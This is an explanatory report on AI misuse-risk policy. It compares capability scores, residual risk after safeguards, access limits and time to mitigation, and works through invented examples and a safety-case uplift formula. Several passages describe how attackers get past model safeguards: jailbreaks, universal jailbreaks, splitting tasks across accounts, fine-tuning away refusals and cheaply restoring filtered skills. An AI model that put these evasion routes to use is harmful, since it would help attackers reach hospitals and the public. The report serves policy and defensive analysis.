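# What AI safety rules should change: capability scores, risk left after safeguards, access, or time to mitigation

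## What are capability scores, safeguards and residual risk?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for skills that could help someone cause serious harm, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment or breaking into a computer network. A model's result on such a test is its capability score. The companies also add safeguards, which are measures that make a model harder to misuse. The danger that remains is the residual risk, and somebody has to judge how large it is. A high capability score doesn't necessarily mean a high residual risk.

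### One request, followed through

Take a user who wants to break into a hospital's network and asks a model for an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw in the hospital's software. The model is hosted: it runs on the developer's own computers, and the user reaches it through a website or another program. Every prompt and every answer therefore passes through machines that the developer controls. (An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, offers no such control, and most of the steps below fall away.)

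An input filter checks the prompt. The filter is usually a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several designs in its report on safeguards. Some developers ask a second language model whether the text is harmful, and some train a model specifically for the job. Others use a linear probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and detects signs of harmful requests in the main model's internal calculations, but may miss unfamiliar kinds of harmful request.

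If the prompt gets through, the model may refuse to answer. Developers train it to do so with examples of refusals and rewards for answers that human raters or other AI systems prefer. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves its underlying ability in place. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo this training, and that prompts worded to get around refusals, called jailbreaks, can sometimes work too.

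Next, an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Some developers use milder measures than blocking. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests.

Monitoring continues after the conversation ends. Automated systems search stored conversations for patterns that no single message reveals, staff review the flagged cases, and the developer can ban the account. An attacker can split a task into innocent-looking requests across several accounts, which a filter that checks one message at a time will tend to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, treats this as part of the threat. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about one answer slipping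 past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to make that help slow and tedious to get. That expectation is a hypothesis, and it seems weaker for software, where one working exploit may be all the attacker wants.

Testers get the capability score from the middle of this path by questioning the model itself, ideally with the filters and refusals disabled. Residual risk begins at the end of the path, with the harmful help that still reaches the user and what the user manages to do with it.

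Many published safeguard tests cover only part of the path a user goes through. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers it uses in production, and says the tests measure only one layer of safeguards. Evaluators can also credit the wrong layer. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, found that 55.3 points of the apparent effect came from the model provider's own blocking, while the two added controllers under test contributed −4.3 and 0.0 points. The study concludes that evaluators should test the whole path, which seems right for assessing residual risk.

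### Why testers remove the refusals

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how refusals affect a score. It has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how that people mostly pick up by doing the work. OpenAI's warning line is 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33%, but it refused 16 others. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct, the score rose to 54 out of 60, or 90.00%. Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 right to reach the warning line, and we can't tell from these two scores whether it would have.

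Testing a helpful-only model, a version without refusals or filters, removes most of this guesswork. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) also calls this a "pre-mitigation model". The "pre" can mislead, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a version without refusals may never have existed. In that case the developer has to make one specially for testing.

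Testers also want the helpful-only result because attackers may remove the safeguards too. Attackers can find a jailbreak, retrain the model through a fine-tuning service (which lets customers adapt a model with their own data), or steal the parameters. The result is an estimate of the capabilities they would then have.

Developers need test results from both the helpful-only version and the finished model. If the helpful-only version has dangerous skills and the finished model refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues think that a hosted release with restrictions may be acceptable but an open-weight release clearly isn't. If the skills are absent and the refusals are poor, the model may still be safe to release, but its developer has to improve the refusals before a more capable successor arrives. Anthropic reports that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused influence-campaign tasks. That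 alone wouldn't show whether the model had the skill to run a campaign, but Anthropic also found that the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run one autonomously.

Both kinds of test tend to understate the risk. Testers may not discover everything the helpful-only model can do, and they can't find every jailbreak that works on the finished model. A reassuring result on either test is therefore weaker evidence than a worrying one.

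### Inherent risk and residual risk

Ordinary risk management has separate terms for risk before and after safeguards. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *inherent risk* as the risk to an organisation when its managers have taken no direct action to alter the severity, and *residual risk* as the portion that remains after security measures.

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) shows how an organisation applies these ideas. The organisation multiplies the loss from an event by its probability, records the result in a register, chooses a response and then recalculates. In the paper's made-up register, the theft of a PC from the reception area has a likelihood of 0.75 and an impact of 0.1, which gives an exposure of 7.5%. The organisation accepts this risk and spends nothing. A ransomware attack rates 0.9 on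 both scales, and the organisation spends $3.7 million on separating its networks and improving its backups. Some risk remains in both cases, and the register lists the person responsible for it.

Safety engineers think in much the same way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It gives the example of a nuclear plant, which by its nature always carries some chance of a radiological spill. Someone therefore has to decide how much of that chance to tolerate.

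For AI, it's hard to say who should accept the residual risk. A company that accepts the risk of its own PC being stolen bears most of the loss itself, but when criminals misuse a model, most of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision, like the patients of the hospital above. OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, on the recommendation of an internal advisory group. Feakins and colleagues want regulators and users to share in such decisions.

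A high score from a helpful-only model is evidence about what the model could do for an attacker. It doesn't measure inherent risk, which also depends on how many attackers there are and how much damage they would do. Those have to be estimated from other evidence.

### From attempt to harm

The expected harm from misuse is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. An "attempt" is one person's whole effort, however many prompts it takes. The figures below are invented and only show which factor each change affects. The last three rows start from the more capable model in the second row.

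| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 5% | $1 million | $10 million |
| More capable model, same safeguards | 200 | 10% | $1.5 million | $30 million |
| Stronger safeguard added | 200 | 2% | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Access restricted instead | 40 | 10% | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Software patch instead | 200 | 1% | $1.5 million | $3 million |

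A more capable model raises the chance of success, and probably the harm per success, since a better exploit can reach more machines. It may also attract people who wouldn't have tried before, an effect the table doesn't include. With a stronger safeguard, the expected harm falls below its starting level even though the model is more capable.

Safeguards mainly lower the chance of success, which depends on the number of tries as well as the refusal rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement published two days before the model's release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that each new try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals. The chance of at least one success would be about 59% in ten tries, but about 23% if the developer banned the account after three. These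 aren't estimates for Astra, because real tries aren't independent and the production filters would stop some of them, but they show why monitoring and bans can matter as much as the refusal rate.

Restricting access reduces the number of attempts made with this particular model, but some of the 160 people shut out in the table may turn to another model or steal a vetted user's account. A software patch lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. It protects the hospital whatever tool the attacker has, provided that the hospital installs it. Other defences in society, such as good backups, reduce the harm that a successful attack does to the hospital.

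The types of control that Quinn and colleagues list for ordinary security act on the same links. Deterrent controls, such as the threat of prosecution, reduce attempts. Preventative controls reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, and corrective controls reduce the damage afterwards. Detective controls give warning of an attack, which helps only if someone acts on the warning.

### What is left, and what the model added

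Residual risk is all the expected harm that remains after safeguards. Marginal risk is the amount by which residual risk exceeds some baseline. In the third row of the table, the residual risk is $6 million. If the same attackers would have done $4 million of harm without the model, using search engines and older tools, the marginal risk is $2 million. If they could have downloaded a rival model that was nearly as good, the baseline might be $5.5 million and the marginal risk $0.5 million, though the expected harm to victims would still be $6 million.

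Developers have a reason to care about marginal risk because it's the part they can affect by releasing or withholding a model. OpenAI frames its biological threat models this way, looking for "counterfactual uplift". Uplift is the rise in expected harm, or in an attacker's chance of success, that a model causes compared with a stated baseline. A claim about marginal risk means little without that baseline. Marginal risk can also look small for every developer in turn, as each points to the others' models, while the total risk grows.

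Comparing a model with a helpful-only version, which has no safeguards, measures how much harm the safeguards prevent. If the attackers in the example would do $45 million of harm with the helpful-only version, the safeguards have prevented $39 million of it. The Frontier Model Forum mentions this comparison as one way of modelling residual risk, but safeguards can prevent a great deal of harm and still leave an unacceptable amount.

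### Triggers and outcomes

If a rule isn't meant to lower capability scores, it should target something else, and there are three main candidates. Residual misuse risk is the expected harm from misuse that remains once safeguards are in place. Access is who can use a dangerous capability, and on what terms. Time to mitigation is the time between a capability appearing and defences against it being ready.

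The release of Astra involved capability, residual risk, access and time to mitigation. The model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which means that, given suitable tools and access, it can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each stage. OpenAI took several steps in response, none of which was meant to lower its score. It strengthened refusals and monitoring, which affects residual risk, and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It also delayed parts of the development and release by several weeks while it tested the protections, and reported the flaws Astra had found to the software's maintainers so they could fix them.

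In the two-stage policies that the Frontier Model Forum describes, capability scores trigger measures to reduce risk. When a model crosses a capability threshold (a level of dangerous skill fixed in advance), the developer must add safeguards and evaluate the risk. The developer then judges whether the residual risk is acceptable.

Road safety works the same way. Suppose a council measures how fast cars pass a school and, after a high reading, builds a crossing and railings so that fewer children get hurt. Injuries may fall even if drivers go just as fast, and anyone who looked only at the speed readings would think the money had been wasted. The council still needs those readings to know where to build. It would also have good reason to slow the traffic if it could, since a faster car does more damage when it hits someone.

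## Why is a lower capability score not the aim of most AI rules?

Most AI rules let developers build more capable models but require more protection as the models improve. The argument for this is that dangerous skills come with general progress, so it's hard to limit them without limiting other skills, and that defenders can often use the same skills. On this view, a rule should treat a high score as a sign that the developer must address the risk, and judge the developer by what it does. This argument mostly holds, but it has important exceptions.

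### Do dangerous skills rise with general progress?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked the rise in their hacking skills. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated how long a human expert would need for each task, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

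In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI couldn't say whether they marked a new, faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tests were too easy to show its limit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen other cyber tests and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

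The doubling time also depends on how AISI runs the tests. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure. AISI has since reported that raising such caps changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve. A law that set a target for the doubling time would therefore partly be setting a target for how many tokens testers allow.

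AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to finish. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results from a harder range, which had taken AISI five months to build and had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, took control of the target systems in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for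 GPT-6 Astra.

AISI had switched the safeguards off, so these are capability scores. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits of the test. Nobody was defending the network, some Windows protections were off, and a faulty router setting let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But AISI thinks a larger budget or human guidance could have produced better results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI sees no evidence of the acceleration slowing.

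The scores have clearly risen, but the argument also depends on general progress being the cause. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, without developers training for it. The rates of improvement are at least consistent with that. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures how long a software task models can complete. This is close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for hacking.

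If AISI is right, a developer told to lower a model's hacking score would probably have to make the model worse at programming. But the trend happened while the main rules weren't meant to slow it, so it doesn't show that governments can't.

### Do defenders benefit from the same skills?

Lowering a model's capability score would take a tool away from defenders as well as attackers, because both have to find a flaw in software before they can repair or exploit it. The hospital's own security staff could use a capable model to find the weakness and patch it before anyone exploits it. AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, has published advice on using models for this.

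But attackers and defenders may not gain equally. An attacker may need only one unpatched machine, while the defender has to protect every machine. A hospital with three overworked IT staff may get much less from a new model than a criminal group does. Zero Energy doesn't help settle the question, since the network had no human defenders. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautioned that the test didn't prove a model could evade a capable security team.

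The argument is also weaker for narrower skills. A model that helps chemists design medicines has obvious benefits, even though it may also help someone design toxins. But knowing how to get a dangerous order past a DNA supplier's checks has few legitimate uses apart from testing those checks. Society would lose very little if a developer could remove that skill without damaging the rest of the model.

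### How does a tolerable risk become a capability threshold?

If scores are going to rise, a rule needs a way to decide when a score is high enough to matter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold counts the operations used in training. Developers can check it early, but it is a very rough guide to danger, so it works best as a first filter. A capability threshold is a better guide. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage.

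Other industries already have risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Such industries commonly require an operator whose risk falls between two such limits to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

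Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that precisely. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest a less direct method. A company or regulator first states how much risk it will tolerate. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm it could cause. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

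Suppose, with invented figures again, that a regulator tolerates $12 million of expected harm a year from one kind of cyberattack. Criminals make 200 attempts a year, and each success does $1 million of damage, so the regulator tolerates 12 successes, or a 6% success rate. Testers give helpful-only models to people with the skills of a typical attacker, and find that these people succeed more than 6% of the time once a model can complete a four-hour hacking task by itself. The regulator sets the capability threshold at four hours. A developer whose model reaches the threshold has to add safeguards that bring the success rate back to 6% or less.

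The four-hour threshold is right only if all the other figures stay the same, and they can change even when the model doesn't. If attempts double to 400, the tolerable success rate falls to 3%, and the threshold is too lenient. If better backups halve the damage from each attack, the tolerable rate rises to 12%, and the threshold is too strict.

Koessler and colleagues call capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk, but they still want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because risk estimates are so unreliable. They would use risk thresholds as one input when setting the capability thresholds. They found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may be unable to reach the model or society may have improved its defences.

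Risk thresholds can also express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars. Without a common unit, a company could set a much stricter threshold for biology than for hacking and not notice.

### Why can two equally capable models carry different risks?

The most obvious reason is that safeguards can change how a model responds without changing the underlying model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants that shared the same underlying model but had different protections. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, asked each variant for help with evading screening. An early variant, tested with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

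A test of the underlying model's biological skills would have shown little of this difference. The classifiers would still have protected users from the early variant's weakness as long as they worked, but if somebody had bypassed them, one fewer layer of protection would have remained.

The rest of the difference comes from outside the model. Besides the number of attackers, Koessler and colleagues point to their resources, their willingness to act and how well society has prepared. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that AISI makes a similar point about Zero Energy. A real attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain a first foothold in the network, and avoid or outpace any security team on duty. The same model therefore poses different risks to a network with a good security team than to one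 without a team.

### What do laws and company policies ask developers to change?

The EU AI Act first filters general-purpose models by compute, classifying a model as posing "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Koessler and colleagues note that the Act also requires the residual risk of a "high-risk AI system" to be "judged to be acceptable". That rule is in a separate part of the Act, and the duties for general-purpose models don't repeat its wording.

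Developers can show that they comply with the general-purpose rules by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks its safety chapter may influence norms worldwide. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they should keep assessing whether their mitigations work. They also recognise that they will often need to use at least the state of the art, a standard that rises as methods improve.

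The Code also calls for signatories to develop criteria for accepting a risk, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. Before putting a model on the market, they must send the EU's AI Office a report on its risks. According to the summary, the Code's examples of mitigations include filtering the training data, changing how the model behaves and releasing it in stages. Filtering is the most likely of these to lower a capability score, and the Code offers it as one option among several.

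METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework based mainly on the safety chapter. It has separate sections for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, showing that mitigations are effective, and estimating when models will reach higher risk tiers, so a developer who follows it would have to plan for scores to rise.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it's legally unclear what would count as a violation.

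The table compares these laws with the company policies. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it shows the original design as Koessler and colleagues described it in 2024. Companies have since revised their frameworks.

| Law or policy | When it applies | What the developer has to do | What is supposed to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Training used more than 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Level of risk, security and reporting |
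| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The developer has signed and its model poses systemic risk | Set criteria for acceptable risk, add mitigations and check them, report before release | Level of risk, measured against the developer's criteria |
| California SB 53 | The company is a large frontier developer | Publish a safety framework and keep to it | Public knowledge of the developer's plans, and whether it follows them |
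| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | A model nears a named capability | Put matching safety measures in place | Strength of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | A model nears a capability threshold | Add safety measures before the model crosses it | Strength of safeguards |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model reaches a threshold such as Critical for cybersecurity | Add safeguards that the company's leadership judges sufficient | Risk left after safeguards |

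None of these rules requires a developer to lower a capability score. They do leave the developer a lot of freedom to decide how much risk is too much, and critics have focused on that.

### Do the frameworks say how much risk is acceptable?

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition for when they applied.

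Stelling and colleagues want a company to state the risk it will tolerate as a probability and a severity of harm. The company would then pair a measurement of the danger with a measurement of the safeguards. In the invented example above, the first might be whether a model can complete a four-hour hacking task, and the second might be how many hours skilled testers need to get past the safeguards. If the first measurement reached its threshold, the second would have to reach its own, and the company would have to explain why that kept the residual risk below the level it said it would tolerate.

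Under a law like SB 53, which fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, it's hard to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk acceptable if it never said what risk it would accept. A company can also loosen an unstated limit without anyone outside noticing. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors' models, which could weaken standards across the industry.

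The companies have some defence. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since it is being compared with industries that have decades of practice. Their criteria also build on a framework from an earlier paper by one member of the team. The criteria measure whether a commitment is present in the document, not whether it is good or whether the company honours it, so a company could score badly and still act carefully.

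A better defence of leaving out a numerical risk limit is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough for the number to mean much. Koessler and colleagues share this worry, and add that companies may be tempted to produce artificially low estimates to meet the limit. These problems seem a good reason not to let the number alone decide a release, but they don't justify leaving it out. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk thresholds first and use them to set capability thresholds. Even a rough limit would let outsiders ask why a company put its capability threshold where it did. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the best claim to set the limit.

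Without any new science, a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best practices found among the twelve. It would still score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance. This suggests that this part is harder or that nobody has tried very hard yet.

### When should the score itself come down?

A developer can sometimes prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing the relevant material from its training data. The aim is then a lower score on tests of that skill. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tried this by removing viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. The models became meaningfully worse at tasks such as predicting the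 effects of mutations in viral proteins, but largely kept their performance on other proteins. The loss was concentrated in viruses that infect humans, and it grew as the models increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

A dangerous skill can sometimes be separated from the useful ones, but viral proteins are an unusually easy case. If hacking skill is a by-product of good programming, there may be no comparable set of files to remove from the training data.

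Maiwald and colleagues also restored the filtered models' lost performance by training them further on sequences from the missing virus families. Even for the largest models, this took only about $80 of computing, although an attacker would also need the right data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says that filtering often takes much more computing to reverse than refusal training does, and that some developers have cited it as a justification for releasing a model's parameters. A regulator shouldn't accept the low score alone as evidence that release is justified, and should instead use the score the model gets after somebody competent has tried to restore the skill.

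For open-weight models in general, the capability score is close to the residual risk, or at least to the part of it that the developer controls. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes tests of several such models, whose capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and whose safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove. The developer therefore has to act before release, by weakening the dangerous skill or keeping the parameters private.

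Other obstacles remain even when a model's safeguards are gone. Guerra points out that someone planning a biological attack would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Screening DNA orders or detecting misuse early can therefore lower the risk without lowering the model's score. But governments and suppliers have to do most of that work, so regulators have good reason to consider raw capability when they write rules for developers of open-weight models. The same concern can apply to hosted models, because AISI found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on hacking.

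Some proposals aim to slow the growth of AI capabilities. A letter from AI company employees in July 2026 and an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in September both favoured pacing AI development. Capability scores would still rise under pacing, but more slowly, which would give defenders more time between one level of danger and the next.

The length of hacking tasks that models can complete has to double three times to go from one hour to eight. That takes 24 months at AISI's estimate of one doubling every eight months, and about 14 at its estimate of one every 4.7 months. Returning to the slower rate would give defenders roughly ten extra months. They'd have to use the time well, and slower progress would also delay the tools that help them find flaws. The gain could be smaller if a limit bound only some developers and the others kept going at the faster rate.

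A developer can also make its pace depend on its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues think frameworks should commit a company to pausing development or deployment whenever it can't meet its own standard of protection. A company with strong safeguards could then continue, however high its models' capability scores. Most of the frameworks they assessed used weaker wording for steps as serious as a pause, closer to "may consider".

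## How is residual misuse risk calculated?

To keep residual risk below a limit, a company needs a way to estimate it. AISI has published a method with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT in the form of an example safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as a way to connect safeguard tests to release decisions. For example, if testers need nine hours to get past a model's filters, the company also has to know how many attackers would spend that long and what they would gain before it can decide whether to release the model.

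The example concerns a hypothetical developer with a hosted assistant. The attackers are novices who want to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

### What goes into the calculation?

The method treats safeguards as a way of wasting an attacker's time. The longer someone works on an attempt, the more likely it is to succeed. A helpful model lets the attacker reach the same chance of success sooner, and safeguards slow the attacker down again.

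To measure the delay, the developer hires a red team to try to get past its safeguards. The team receives a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attack. Its members can reword a request, split it into parts or buy a jailbreak on the black market, as a real attacker might. A grader compares the answers they extract with the helpful-only model's answers. To plot the evasion-cost curve, the developer records the total time the team needs to get one answer, two answers and so on, and adds the time that attackers would lose to account bans.

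The curve will look too reassuring if the red team doesn't try hard. The researchers would pay contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards. They wouldn't let contractors own shares in the company, because shareholders may prefer a smooth release. They would also drop contractors who perform much worse than the rest.

Most of the other figures come from experts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the figure comes from |
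|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts a year | Experts |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Experts |
| f(t) | How the time that attackers invest is spread, from short attempts to long ones | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with a helpful-only assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests that a novice makes per day to the helpful-only assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
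| r | Number of requests answered so far | Runs from zero upwards |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r answers | Red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the safeguarded assistant | The formula below |

The safeguards enter the calculation through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The right-hand side is the chance of success after r requests to the helpful-only assistant, which take r/Q days. The left-hand side is the same chance for someone using the safeguarded assistant, who needs extra time E(r) to reach it. For example, a novice who makes three requests a day takes ten days to make thirty requests to the helpful-only assistant. If the red team spent another ten days evading the safeguards to get thirty answers, the novice needs twenty days to get equally far with the safeguarded assistant.

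The next step is to average the chance of success over all the attackers, since some give up after a few weeks and others persist for most of a year. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the risk:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

R_post is the residual risk from this kind of attack. U is the uplift, or the marginal risk compared with a world without the assistant. In the paper, the second formula has p_pre where this report uses p_none. This looks like a misprint, because the paper defines R_none as the risk with no assistant. With p_pre in the baseline, any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make the uplift negative.

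### What does the calculation show when a model improves?

The figures in this example are invented. Attackers make 20 attempts a year. Of these attackers, 60% spend 4 weeks on an attempt, 30% spend 12 and 10% spend 40. The safeguards force them to spend an hour on evasion for every hour of use, so someone who spends 4 weeks gets only 2 weeks of useful help.

| Situation | Success after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | After 40 weeks | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
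|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.082 | – |
| Helpful-only assistant | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 0.340 | 0.258 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 0.148 | 0.066 |
| Better model, same safeguards | 0.4% | 1.8% | 7% | 0.296 | 0.214 |
| Better model, about 2.5 hours of evasion per hour of use | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.8% | 0.148 | 0.066 |

For the first row, the sum is 20 × (60% × 0.1% + 30% × 0.5% + 10% × 2%) = 0.082 successes a year, or about one every 12 years. The helpful-only assistant would raise the rate to one every 3 years, and the safeguards lower it to one every 7. The table counts successes, so the uplift still has to be multiplied by the damage per success. If each success did $10 billion of damage, an uplift of 0.066 successes a year would add an expected $660 million of damage a year.

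The fourth row doubles the attacker's chance of success at every point on the helpful-only curve and leaves the safeguards unchanged. A red team would get the same result as before, since evasion takes just as long. But the uplift more than triples, from 0.066 to 0.214, which a regulator who looked only at safeguard tests would miss.

To bring the uplift back down to 0.066, the developer has to make attackers spend roughly two to three hours on evasion for each hour of use. The exact figure depends on how we draw the success curve between the points given, but 2.5 is a reasonable estimate. Attackers then spend about 29% of their time on useful work, compared with half before. So a developer can hold residual risk steady while a capability score rises, but only with much stronger safeguards.

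The example also assumes that evading safeguards takes the same amount of time on every attempt. A universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, takes a long time to find but very little time to reuse. Suppose an attacker needs two weeks to find one and no additional time to reuse it. People who spend 4 weeks still get 2 weeks of help, as in the third row, but those who spend 40 weeks now get 38. The uplift is about 0.19, nearly three-quarters of what it would be without safeguards. Developers therefore have a strong reason to patch jailbreaks quickly and ban accounts, so that attackers have to spend that time repeatedly.

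The estimate also shouldn't fall below p_none, the attackers' chance of success without the assistant. If evasion became difficult enough, the equation would give a lower value than that, but a sensible attacker would stop using the assistant instead.

### What happens if the safeguards fail after release?

After release, far more people look for ways around the safeguards. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case in which someone releases a universal jailbreak and the assistant starts behaving like the helpful-only version. In the simulation, attackers start at random times, and some are partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears. The yearly risk passes the developer's limit about three months later and eventually levels off.

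The delay arises because attackers still need time to use the help. In the invented example, someone who has spent 12 weeks working against the safeguards has a 0.9% chance of success, the same as someone who has used the helpful-only assistant for 6 weeks. Another 6 weeks without safeguards raise the chance to 2%, compared with roughly 1.4% if the safeguards had kept working.

The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month. It can improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant. The researchers conclude that this is fast enough because one month is well under three.

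But the month starts only when the developer identifies the problem. If a group kept its jailbreak private and the developer took more than two months to notice, the correction would come too late. The researchers therefore want the developer to keep testing its safeguards throughout deployment, with a red team that may spend months looking for weaknesses. They suggest that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, could do some of this testing.

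The one-month and three-month periods shouldn't become general rules, because the researchers call the first arbitrary and the second comes from example settings. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, which seems unlikely if instructions for it spread online.

Some attacks also take far less than three months. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month response would come too late. The researchers leave such threats, which could easily include hacking, to future work.

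### How much do the assumptions matter?

The uplift calculation makes six assumptions. The researchers accept that some are false but think developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

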